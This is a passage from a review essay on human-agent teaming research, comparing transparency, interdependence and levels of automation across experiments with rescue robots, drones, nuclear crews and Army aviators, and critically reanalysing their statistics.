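In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) varied both how much the human and robot depended on each other and how the robot communicated. The 72 participants joined by video call, and each steered a figure through a simulated disaster site alongside a virtual robot, an earlier version of the RescueBot that later gave rain forecasts. The site held 28 people and animals, and each team had ten minutes to bring the eight injured ones to a drop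 zone in a set order.

Everyone did the task under two arrangements, half of them starting with one and half with the other:

- *Low interdependence*: the participant and RescueBot each had four victims to rescue and a drop zone of their own, so they hardly needed each other.
- *High interdependence*: they shared all eight victims and one drop zone. RescueBot also could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from injured girls, so it needed the participant's help with both.

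Each participant worked with only one of four versions of the robot, which behaved identically but sent different messages:

- The *silent* robot only asked for help when it needed it. Under low interdependence it never did, so it sent nothing at all.
- The *transparent* robot announced what it was doing, what it had found and what it had decided.
- The *explaining* robot added reasons. For example, it told the participant to pick up a victim because it was not allowed to carry critically injured adults.
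- The *adaptive* robot gave most of its reasons only once, and dropped the less important messages in the last five minutes.

The transparent and explaining robots correspond to Verhagen's distinction between disclosing information and explaining it. The experimenters measured situation awareness with SAGAT. They paused each task twice and each time asked eight questions about the robot, such as where it was and which victims it had found. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers, and workload on the unweighted NASA scale from 0 to 100.

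| Robot | Awareness, low interdependence | Awareness, high interdependence | Workload, low | Workload, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% | 39.4 | 44.6 |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% | 34.6 | 39.2 |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% | 33.9 | 36.7 |
| Explaining | 47% | 71% | 30.2 | 37.2 |

Under low interdependence, people knew significantly more about all three communicating robots than about the silent one. Seven of the eight questions had five possible answers and the eighth asked for a place on the map, so blind guessing would score about 17.5%. People with the silent robot therefore knew practically nothing about it, and they had little reason to learn more.

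Under high interdependence, only the explaining robot was significantly better than the silent one. People with the silent robot now answered more than half the questions correctly, which left less room for the other versions to improve on it.

Participants trusted all three communicating robots far more than the silent one, but adding reasons did not increase trust further. Communication had no measurable effect on workload, though average workload was highest with the silent robot. Groups of 18 are too small to rule out that adding reasons raised workload by several points, but the averages show no sign of this. Communication also had no significant effect on team performance, which combined speed, the number of victims rescued and whether the team rescued them in the right order.

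High interdependence had a larger effect than any of the messages. Average workload rose from 34.5 to 39.4, while trust, reliance and team performance fell. Verhagen and colleagues point out that this conflicts with earlier studies, in which closer interdependence improved both performance and people's feelings about the agent.

### Was interdependence the cause?

Most of these changes are hard to interpret because the two arrangements differed in more than interdependence. RescueBot was also less capable under high interdependence, where it could not carry some of the victims. The trust questionnaire asked about its reliability and efficiency, among other things, and a robot with that limitation deserves a lower rating for efficiency. The lower trust may therefore be good calibration and have nothing to do with depending on the robot.

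Verhagen and colleagues consider this explanation themselves, and also suggest that people judge a partner more critically when they depend on it. The later rain experiment is slight evidence against the second suggestion, because the human and agent needed each other equally and trust before the first error was not lower in the groups with joint actions.

Trust hardly changed between the arrangements for people with the silent robot and fell only for those whose robot communicated. Transparency could have helped people adjust their trust when the robot became less capable. But trust in the silent robot was already so low that it had little room to fall, and that robot also had to reveal its limits when it asked for help.

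The drop in reliance is even less informative. Reliance was the share of victims that the participant found first but RescueBot rescued. Under low interdependence, RescueBot was responsible for four of the eight victims, so participants who found one of those would normally leave it to the robot however little they trusted it. Under high interdependence, RescueBot could not carry the critically injured adults, so participants had to. The measure would have fallen even if participants had been just as willing to rely on the robot.

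Team performance has a similar problem. With separate drop zones, the two partners could work in parallel, each on a sequence of four victims. With one sequence of eight, a partner carrying the fifth victim had to wait at the drop zone until the fourth had arrived. Waiting reduced the time left over, which made up a third of the performance score.

Three of the eight situation awareness questions differed between conditions, which complicates what looks like the most positive effect of interdependence. Under low interdependence, participants were asked what RescueBot would do next, which of their own victims it had found, and where it had found a particular one. Under high interdependence, they were asked instead which victims it had rescued, which it was unable to carry, and which it was unable to identify. The answers to the last two never change during the task, so the rise in situation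 awareness may partly reflect the change in questions, although people who need a robot probably do pay it more attention.

A rough calculation suggests that easier questions could account for most of the rise in awareness scores. If participants had answered all three replacement questions correctly and done no better than before on the other five, awareness of the silent robot would have risen from 18% to 49%, and awareness of the explaining robot from 47% to 67%. The actual scores were 56% and 71%. However, nobody is likely to have answered the new questions perfectly.

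The new questions may also have favoured the explaining robot. When it asked for help, it gave a reason that answered a question the experimenters would later ask. The transparent robot made the same request without the reason. Two questions out of eight are worth 25 percentage points, more than the explaining robot's 15-point lead over the silent one. Knowing what a partner cannot do is useful, but it would be a narrower benefit than a better overall understanding of what the robot is doing. The data are public, so anyone could check the scores question by question.

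The experiment also doesn't show that a robot has to keep repeating its reasons. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that repetition is needed, because only the explaining robot scored significantly higher than the silent one. It led by 15 points, and the adaptive robot, which gave most reasons only once, led by 13. The two-point difference between the explaining and adaptive robots could easily be chance.

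### Sharing goals or knowledge in Blocks World

Other researchers have studied communication in a game called Blocks World for Teams. A team has to find coloured blocks hidden in rooms and deliver them to a drop zone in a given order. The players can share their goals ("I am going to fetch the red block"), their knowledge of the world ("there is a blue block in room 4"), or both.

In the original game, no move requires another player's help. Li, Sun and Miller (2016), in *Communication in Human-Agent Teams for Tasks with Joint Action*, added heavy blocks, which one player can carry out of a room only while another holds the door, so moving them is a joint action. According to Verhagen and colleagues, people then did better with an agent that shared only its goals than with one that also shared its knowledge of the world.

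The extra information did harm, which is a stronger finding than if it had only failed to help. A plausible reason is that the person holding the door needs to know that the agent is coming for the heavy block, and cannot use the contents of four other rooms at that moment. The same facts might be useful to a player searching alone. The amount an agent discloses may therefore matter less than whether the information concerns the next action the two must coordinate.

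In one earlier experiment with the same game, agents that explained their behaviour improved people's experience of the teamwork but did not always improve the team's performance. Similarly, in the RescueBot study, communication raised trust but did not significantly improve performance.

Most of the Blocks World studies used teams of only artificial agents, so they provide limited evidence about transparency for people. A person has to read messages about block positions while walking to the door, whereas a program can store a hundred of them and look one up when it needs it. None of the studies compared teams of people and agents at different levels of interdependence. Even the result with heavy blocks therefore shows only that goals were valuable in a task that already had joint actions, not that they become more valuable as dependence grows.

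### Two people and one agent

When a team contains more than one person, an agent's messages can also affect how the people get along with each other. Eloy and colleagues tested this with 19 teams, each made up of two students and an agent. The teams looked at past crime data for Denver and placed pins on a shared map to mark where the city should station first responders or surveillance. Each student could see records of only some types of crime, such as burglaries and assaults for one and robberies and arson for the other, so they had to share what they knew over a video call.

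The agent, which followed a script, placed 12 pins in each of eight six-minute rounds. Students could move its pins but not delete them. In rounds with high transparency, the agent gave a reason for each pin and showed whether its certainty was high or medium. With low transparency, it only announced the pin and listed its certainty as unknown. The experimenters also varied reliability by making the agent highly certain about either nine of the 12 pins or only three.

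When transparency was low, students trusted the agent less (by 0.30 points) and their human partner slightly less (by 0.13 points), and they rated the team's coordination and cohesion lower. Low reliability reduced trust in the agent by about as much as low transparency did, but had no detectable effect on trust between the students. Transparency did not measurably change mental demand.

An agent that doesn't explain its pins might disrupt a team, because the students then have to discuss whether the pins make sense without knowing why the agent placed them. But students rated the agent and their human partner right after each round, using the same questions with "the AI agent" replaced by "the other person", so a student annoyed with the agent may have given both slightly lower marks.

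The most important result for trust calibration is that Eloy and colleagues found no interaction between transparency and reliability in their effects on trust. Because the transparent agent showed its certainty, students should have been able to trust it more in the reliable rounds and less in the unreliable ones, which would have widened the gap in trust between the two. Instead, transparency seems to have raised trust in both kinds of round, as it might with any agent that sounds reasonable. It also did not significantly change how many of the agent's pins the students left in place.

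The experiment did not vary interdependence. The students depended mainly on each other, since neither had all the crime data, and they could overrule the agent whenever they liked. The experiment therefore shows that transparency can matter within an interdependent team, but not that it matters more there than under supervision.

### Agents that hand over moral decisions

An agent can also change how involved the person is by choosing which decisions to hand over. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, studied this in a simulated fire, with 72 participants and advice from the Rotterdam fire brigade. Participants supervised an agent that searched 14 offices for victims. Some decisions carried moral weight, such as whether to send firefighters to rescue a critically injured person.

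The agent first estimated how morally sensitive the decision was, on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers had built the formulas for this from 1,153 ratings by 54 people. For sending in a firefighter to rescue someone, the formula was

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × R − 1.91 × T − 0.48 × D,

where R is the number of minutes until the building may collapse, T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim far from the source, the sensitivity is about 4.5.

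Each participant worked with two agents in turn. The less autonomous agent left a decision to the participant if the decision's sensitivity was above 3.5, and the more autonomous agent did so only if it was above 5. In this example, the first agent would therefore hand over the decision, while the second would make it alone. Participants could always overrule the allocation by taking a decision back or returning it to the agent. The less autonomous agent gave participants 71% of the decisions, and the more autonomous agent gave them 19%.

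Participants rated the less autonomous agent as more ethical and sincere (5.81 versus 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 7), but not significantly more capable. They also agreed more with how it divided the decisions. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer being more involved to having a more autonomous agent.

The direct evidence for that preference is modest. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the agents, even though one handed over almost four times as many decisions as the other. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. If people were equally likely to prefer either agent, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 11 would still occur about 8% of the time. Nearly half of the supervisors did not notice who was making most of the decisions, which is also worrying for supervisory control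 in general.

The agents' explanations changed what people did. One group saw only the options and the estimated sensitivity. A second group also saw how much each factor, such as the temperature, had contributed to the estimate, and a third also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. People who saw consequences overruled the agent more often, mostly by taking decisions back. With the more autonomous agent, they did so more often as the sensitivity rose above about 4.1, while the rate in the other two groups stayed flat.

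Verhagen and colleagues interpret this as people taking on greater moral responsibility. That is reasonable, because a consequence such as "the agent might leave someone behind" reminds the supervisor what is at stake in a way that a contributing factor such as "temperature: +0.9" does not. The interviews support it only weakly. The 22 interviewees gave human control and responsibility as a reason for taking a decision back five times in the group that saw consequences, four times in the group that saw contributing factors, and never in the group that saw neither. Seeing an explanation made a difference, but which kind people saw hardly did.

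The effect on behaviour was also small (Cramér's V was 0.09 on a scale from 0, meaning no association, to 1), and the test treated every decision as independent although the same people made many of them. Explanations had no significant effect on trust or on an overall score for meaningful human control, which combined measures such as awareness of the situation and a sense of responsibility. The study therefore supports a claim about when people step in, but not the suggestion in Verhagen's dissertation that explaining consequences helps people calibrate their trust.

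It is also unclear how often participants should have stepped in. In an earlier survey, people stopped being comfortable with an agent making a decision at a sensitivity of about 4.2. The researchers therefore thought that participants should take back decisions between 4.2 and 5 from the more autonomous agent. On average, participants took back only 27% of these decisions. Some may have trusted the agent too much, and others may not have understood the estimate well enough to challenge it. One participant said they did not understand how the agent calculated the sensitivity, and that they judged each case for themselves.

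Things other than explanations can make people feel responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that when nobody knows who was at fault for a harmful mistake, people take more responsibility for it if their teammate is an AI than if their teammate is human. The proposed reason is that people see humans as the ones who normally have moral obligations at work.

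In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system that offered them one, two, four or six actions. The number of actions affected how morally responsible they considered the person in charge of oversight. Participants rarely rejected all the offered actions, doing so in at most 22 of 700 decisions per condition. An agent that explains the consequences of two options may therefore make its operator feel responsible for choosing between them, without prompting the operator to look for a third.

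### Which information matters more as dependence grows?

Only the RescueBot experiment varied both communication and interdependence, so it provides the only direct evidence on this question. Under low interdependence, awareness scores were 24 points higher when the robot disclosed what it was doing than when it was silent, and giving reasons as well added about three more (averaging the adaptive and explaining robots). Under high interdependence, disclosure added three points and reasons another 11. These results suggest that disclosure matters most when people otherwise have no contact with the robot, and reasons matter most when they have to work closely with it.

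The second half of that pattern could be due to chance. Each person did the task under both arrangements, so dividing a group's average rise in awareness by the paper's t-value for it gives the standard error. The score rose by 16.8 points with the transparent robot and by an average of 24.3 with the two robots that gave reasons. The difference of 7.5 points has a standard error of about 6.5, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 20. The paper reports a significant interaction between communication and interdependence, but that comes mainly from the 38-point rise with the silent robot.

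The division of work offers some further support. When interdependence was high, people with the silent or the transparent robot carried a significantly larger share of the victims themselves, while people with the two robots that gave reasons did not. Verhagen and colleagues speculate that reasons help a team coordinate its work. They also suspect that one message was particularly useful, the one in which RescueBot announced it was going to an area to pick up a particular victim. Someone who reads that message knows the victim is taken care of and can look for the next one.

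This message, like the goals that helped people carry heavy blocks, shows a partner what the agent is about to do and for what purpose. The other candidate is information about what the agent cannot do, which shows the partner where help is needed. Neither requires a long account of how the agent reached its decision. A supervisor deciding whether to take over may benefit more from information about possible consequences, as in the simulated fire, but that study varied the agent's autonomy, not how much the human and agent needed each other's actions.

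Awareness of the robot also seems to matter more in close teamwork. In a statistical model of the RescueBot results, each ten-point increase in awareness was associated with one more point of team performance under low interdependence and 2.7 more under high interdependence. At the higher rate, the explaining robot's 15-point lead in awareness over the silent one would correspond to about four points of performance. The model only describes a correlation, and people who are good at such games may both notice more and rescue more victims. The model also treats two scores from the same person as unrelated.

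The case for giving teammates different information from supervisors therefore still rests more on reasoning about coordination than on measurements. One experiment with 18 people per robot had results in the expected direction, but it changed the robot's abilities and the test questions along with the interdependence.

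## Do people and agents perform better as a team than under supervisory control?

Supervisors tend to perform better with more automation until it fails. Teaming might prevent that drop in performance by keeping them involved, but few experiments have compared teaming with supervisory control directly. Most of those varied the agent's autonomy, its label or the chain of command instead of how much the person and the agent depended on each other.

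### More automation, harder falls

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, later defended it against critics. DOA stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more within one stage of a task or takes on later stages, such as choosing an action.

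Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by automation and by results, counting results as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) ÷ √(A × B).

C is the number of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings, and D the number in opposite orders. A is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and B the number that differ in results. If the most automated of three systems beats the other two, which tie, τ is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or 0.82.

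| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is well supported, but the costs are less certain. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which can only detect an effect in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would double them, from 0.03 to about 0.06 for performance after a breakdown and from 0.05 to about 0.10 for situation awareness. The correlations also measure how consistently results changed with automation, not how much they changed.

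The trade-off looked sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Across six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, average τ was +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers therefore advise keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions if they may have to take over. That advice is sensible, but the −0.90 is uncertain because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

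The meta-analysis found no medium level of automation that brought the benefits without the drawbacks. How much to automate therefore depends on how often the automation fails. If a more automated search saves 5 minutes when it works and adds 2 hours when it doesn't, it saves time on average only if fewer than 4% of searches fail.

### A challenge from the nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised procedure system helped the crews test the plant's pressure relief system. The crews worked by hand in one condition and with increasing degrees of automation in three others. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning found no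 effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with a failure.

Wickens and colleagues object that the automation never failed in this experiment. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system kept working. A more capable assistant ought to help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the assistant itself stops working or gives bad advice, which the crews did not experience.

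They also question the measure of situation awareness, which was based on crews' judgments of how important various plant parameters were at a given moment. An operator may know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With SAGAT, crews would have had to report the state of the valve.

In their own ratings, the crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, which fits the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed. But the experiment did not measure performance in normal operation, and with eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a drop in performance after the valve failed.

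Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and still cautioned designers that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work is lacking. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they had already asked why design guidance relies so heavily on a model of doubtful predictive value.

The objection about the valve seems decisive to me on whether the lumberjack effect is refuted, but it does not show that the effect occurs in nuclear plants.

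Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they call the question open. In the plant study, more automation did no measurable harm. That result is still useful to designers because operators also have to handle faults that start in the plant.

### Changing how much the agent decides

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, varied autonomy among simulated drones that searched desert routes for soldiers. Each participant worked with four drones, which flew themselves and photographed what they found. The four conditions differed in who labelled each find as friendly, enemy or neutral:

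- *Manual*: the participant chose the label without help.
- *Advice*: the drone suggested a label, but the participant had to enter it.
- *Consent*: the drone preselected a label, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- *Veto*: the drone entered the label, and the participant could change it afterwards.

Participants flew one five-minute mission in each condition, in varying order. At the end of each mission, they chose a route free of enemies for a convoy. The drones missed two targets per mission and, except in the manual condition, mislabelled two others. The analysis covered 41 people.

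| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Target identification was significantly better, and workload and distress were significantly lower, with consent and veto than with manual and advice, but consent and veto did not differ significantly from each other. Advice saved little effort because participants still had to check each picture and enter the label.

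Rebensky and colleagues favour consent over veto because participants caught more of the drones' mistakes under consent. This fits the meta-analysis, since the operator still had to approve each decision. They also note that participants chose fewer wrong routes with advice and consent, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion. Even the largest difference, four wrong routes against none, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125 in an exact test).

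Human checking added little in the veto condition. A participant who did nothing would have identified 83% or 85% of the targets, depending on which of the paper's two target counts is right. Participants actually averaged 88.5%, so their checking added about one target per mission.

In Rebensky and colleagues' experiment, participants supervised the drones in every condition, and only the drones' authority over labels changed. The experiment therefore does not compare teammates with tools, despite the paper's title. Ratings of team coordination barely differed between conditions, and 10% to 20% of participants skipped that question. Rebensky and colleagues suspect that the drones still felt like tools to participants.

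Trust ratings did not differ significantly between conditions either. The researchers had excluded six people for extreme trust ratings or for taking unusually many pictures by hand, which they treated as a sign of distrust. Excluding people based on an outcome is awkward in a study of trust, because the most trusting and most distrustful operators may be the ones whose calibration matters most.

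### Treating the agent as a teammate

James Walliser ran two experiments for the dissertation *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents* (2017) that varied the relationship between person and agent rather than the agent's autonomy. Participants defended ships in a naval game with either a human or an autonomous partner. In one experiment, some participants were to see their partner as a teammate, and others were to see theirs as a tool.

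Walliser and colleagues reported in a 2019 article that the teammate framing improved people's feelings and behaviour towards the partner, but not performance. The framing had more effect than the "blue team" label did in the desert-survival experiment. An earlier conference paper on the same question was titled *The Perception of Teamwork With an Autonomous Agent Enhances Affect and Performance*, so the evidence on performance looks unsettled.

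In the other experiment, participants set goals and clarified roles with their partner before playing. This team building improved all the teamwork outcomes, including performance. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report on the project that funded this line of work, concludes that improving the social relationship between people and autonomous systems can improve results.

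The social relationship may not explain all of the improvement. Two partners who agree in advance which part of the sea each will defend are less likely to fire at the same missile or leave a gap. A supervisor could get the same benefit by planning the division of work with an agent that isn't described as a teammate. One experiment changed the framing and the other added preparation, but neither varied interdependence.

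Elizabeth Frost's 2019 dissertation experiment comes closest to comparing the two arrangements directly. Twenty-four participants used a control station to defend a simulated base with uncrewed vehicles, each completing four 30-minute trials. The operator decided how to divide the tasks in the supervisory arrangement, while each partner's role determined their tasks in the teaming arrangement. Twelve participants worked with a human partner and 12 with an autonomous one, and each partner had their own vehicles (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022, *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*).

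The teaming arrangement improved performance on every measure and reduced workload. Teams with an autonomous partner performed as well as teams of two people, although participants communicated more with human partners and rated them higher for trust and reliability.

This result is encouraging for teaming, but the gain may have come from needing less coordination. If roles determine who does what, the operator no longer has to assign tasks during the mission. Frost changed the hierarchy and the division of work at the same time, so the result does not show that closer interdependence helped. The result also rests on only 12 people with an autonomous partner.

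Each partner still needed to see what the other was doing. They shared a display that showed the priority, assignment and completion of each task. According to Frost and colleagues, participants liked the display but wanted to see each task's status at a glance. All of them valued access to their partner's tasks, but they disagreed about whether those tasks should always be on the screen.

### A robot competition

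Johnson and colleagues cite their team's first place among 26 teams in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge as evidence for Coactive Design. The competition's three tasks were driving a vehicle, walking over rough ground and attaching the hose described earlier.

A competition has some advantages over a laboratory experiment. The tasks were hard, the developers had strong reasons to do well, and an outside organisation set the rules. All the teams used the same simulated robot, so better hardware cannot explain the win. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because if all 26 teams had been equally good, any particular team would have had about a 4% chance of winning.

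But the effect of each team's approach to interdependence cannot be isolated from the ranking, because the teams differed in many other ways. The winners may have had better walking software, more skilled programmers or a better-practised operator. Other teams may also have given their operators ways to inspect and correct the robot without calling this Coactive Design.

There is also a selection problem, because if another team had won, it could have credited its own design method just as plausibly. The result shows that Coactive Design is compatible with excellent performance on difficult tasks. To show that it caused the performance, researchers would have to compare similar operators using the same robot with and without the support for interdependence.

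### When coordination is worth its cost

Working together on every task can take longer than dividing the tasks. Suppose an operator and a robot can each search a room in 3 minutes. If they divide 20 rooms between them, they finish in 30 minutes. If they search every room together and need 2 minutes for each, they finish in 40. Two equally fast partners save time by working together only if they are more than twice as fast as one of them working alone.

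The rain experiment made joint work four times as fast, which gave teaming a generous advantage. Teams with the silent or talkative robots did worse under high interdependence, although the robots were also less capable in that condition.

Joint work may be worthwhile even if it is slower, because partners can help each other when something goes wrong. Suppose a robot completes a step 90% of the time, an operator completes it 80% of the time, and their failures are unrelated. The step will succeed 72% of the time if both must complete it, but 98% of the time if either can take over when the other fails.

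A team therefore gets its resilience from optional interdependence, while required interdependence can make it more fragile. Even the 98% figure depends on the partners noticing each other's failures and having time to respond. An operator who is busy with another robot may not notice a failure or have time to respond to it.

Fixed roles can also reduce resilience. According to Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015), in *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, clear roles reduce the coordination a team needs but make it hard to shift work between members. Such roles would help in Frost's base-defence task as long as the work stayed evenly spread, but they could hinder the team if one partner suddenly had five urgent jobs and the other had none.

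Lematta (2019) studied resilience in teams of two people and a synthetic pilot, which flew a simulated reconnaissance aircraft. Over ten missions, the experimenters introduced failures in the automation and in the pilot. High-performing teams tried more new kinds of interaction, such as messages with new content or between a new sender and recipient, than middle-performing teams did. Trying new ways of communicating may help a team work around a failure, but good teams may also have more time to experiment. The study had no supervisory arrangement for comparison.

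Supervision looks like the better choice for separate, predictable jobs. For example, several drones can photograph different routes without waiting for the operator, who can check the results afterwards. The case for supervision is weaker if an unnoticed mistake would be serious, because the operator may catch fewer mistakes when the drones don't need approval.

Supervisors of several agents can also misjudge how much to trust each one. Shaw describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four drones that identified vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students, one drone was only 70% accurate while the other three were perfect. Students who received no information about accuracy trusted and checked all four drones about equally. Those who learned the accuracy rates and received feedback trusted the unreliable drone less, but their performance improved only slightly. One unreliable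 agent can therefore lead a supervisor to waste time checking reliable ones, and better-calibrated trust may not save much of that time.

Teaming seems to work better than supervisory control when each partner has something the other lacks and the next step depends on what they find together, as when a rescue robot detects tapping and the operator knows the building plans. Teaming also suits jobs in which the operator may have to take over, if working together keeps the operator informed and their skills fresh.

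### Control as collaboration

In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) extend the case for teaming from performance to control. They compare supervisory control with human-machine teaming, using examples from defence and security. They are particularly concerned with systems based on foundation models (large AI models trained on vast amounts of data and usable for many tasks), which can respond differently to the same input. They conclude that control is better understood as the product of collaboration among several agents than as exclusive human supervision.

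This fits with how hard it is to supervise an unpredictable system. A supervisor usually intervenes when a machine isn't doing what it should. But if an agent can reach a goal in many ways, the supervisor may not recognise a bad approach until it has failed. An operator who exchanges information with the agent as it works has more chances to redirect it.

The usual objection is that sharing agency blurs responsibility. If a person and an agent together make a decision that kills a civilian, the person can blame the agent's recommendation and the developer can blame the person's reply. The agent cannot answer for the death. Calling control collaborative could spread responsibility so widely that nobody accepts it.

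Putting a person in charge does not by itself solve this problem. In the drone experiment's veto condition, participants were allowed to correct every label but caught fewer of the mistakes. In the simulated fire, many supervisors did not notice that the two agents differed in how much they decided. Blaming such supervisors for every error would formally establish who is responsible without giving anyone real control.

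Responsibility can also stay clear when the work is shared. In the consent condition, the drone proposed each label and the participant approved it, so a record could show what each had contributed. For decisions that may lead to deaths, a team could find and compare the options together while one named person keeps the authority to approve an action. That person would need enough time and information to refuse, and the organisation that sets the pace of work would be responsible for providing both.

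## Do the findings hold for professionals and for current AI agents?

A student who works with a scripted agent for an hour has no habits from years on the job, and the session is too short for boredom to set in. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with agents, published between 2007 and 2024. Most of this research examined how the partners divide roles and coordinate, and very little examined how a team improves over a long period. Two recent projects involved professionals, and several 2026 studies look at people who oversee agents built on large language models.

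### Army pilots and adaptive automation

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Each aviator did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: putting out warning lights, tuning a radio to spoken instructions, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. An automated assistant could take over any of these tasks, performing about as well as a novice or slightly better.

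The assistant estimated the pilot's workload from what was happening in the four tasks. A task was due to be automated when the estimate passed an upper limit, and returned to the pilot when it fell below a lower limit. Under forced handoff, the assistant made these changes itself and the pilot could not overrule it. Under voluntary handoff, it only lit up a switch to suggest the change. The transparent display had an extra panel with the estimated workload and the limits, while the opaque display showed only the switches. Every aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations of handoff and display.

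| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA scale, 0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking score | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
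| Trust in the assistant's performance (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload and harmed situation awareness, and they advise the Army to use opaque displays by default. Their own averages contradict much of this. Workload scores on the NASA questionnaire did not differ between the displays. Only two of the ten individual workload measures differed significantly, the multitasking and warning-light scores, and the aviators did better on both with the transparent display. With that display, they were also much better at anticipating what would come next, although they understood the current situation slightly less well.

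A sign error could explain the contradiction. The researchers reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, then combined all the measures into composite scores whose direction is arbitrary. A higher composite score therefore need not mean more workload. Like the averages, the weights in a later step of their analysis link the opaque display to worse multitasking and anticipation. Unless the averages are wrong, the study gives no good reason to hide information from pilots.

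The evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of transparency, because the extra panel let the aviators adjust how the assistant made its decisions as well as giving them more information. One question about anticipation was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which has little to do with flying.

The evidence for voluntary handoff is stronger. Aviators who made the switches themselves scored about 0.84 for understanding, against 0.64 under forced handoff, and did far better on the radio task. Part of the gain in understanding may be trivial, because one question asked which tasks had recently been automated, and people tend to remember switches they made themselves. Aviators were also slightly worse at reporting the current state of the display under voluntary handoff (0.56 against 0.64), a drawback the researchers leave out of their summary.

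An overall test of the trust measures favoured voluntary handoff (p = 0.002) and found no significant effect of transparency (p = 0.098). But scores on the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly in either comparison. The only individual measure that differed significantly was how much the aviators looked at the fuel task while it was automated, and they looked at it less under voluntary handoff. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. However, under forced handoff the fuel task could return to the aviators at any moment, so they had good reason to watch it however much they trusted the assistant. The assistant's reliability also never changed, so the study cannot show whether trust adjusts to reliability.

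With 24 people each doing every condition, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, measured on each person's change from one condition to the other. If those changes had a standard deviation of 8 points on the NASA scale, the study would often miss a true difference of less than about 5 points. It therefore rules out a large effect on reported workload, but not a modest one.

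The participants were professionals, but the task did not use their professional skills. A pilot with thousands of flight hours knows how a helicopter behaves in bad weather, but that knowledge does not help with balancing two simulated fuel tanks using a mouse.

### A search robot for firefighters

For his dissertation, Verhagen instead based the task on what firefighters told him they needed. They said their biggest problem was driving a robot by camera through smoke, and they wanted it to navigate more independently while they kept explicit control. He built TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching) to meet both requests.

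In TEAMS, the operator marks doors, victims and obstacles on a map as the robot finds its way through a building. The robot then scores each place within its range from 0 to 1, using 22 rules based on discussions with firefighters. A place scores very high if the robot can reach it quickly and it is close to a door and a victim. It scores very low if it is far away, the path is cluttered and an obstacle is beside the door. The robot proposes the three best places, the operator picks one, and the robot drives there by itself.

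The display explains each proposal with scores on the map and a chart of the factors behind the three best and three worst places. Operators can hide the scores, the three worst places and the labels on the chart. The explanation is accurate because the chart shows the same numbers the rules use.

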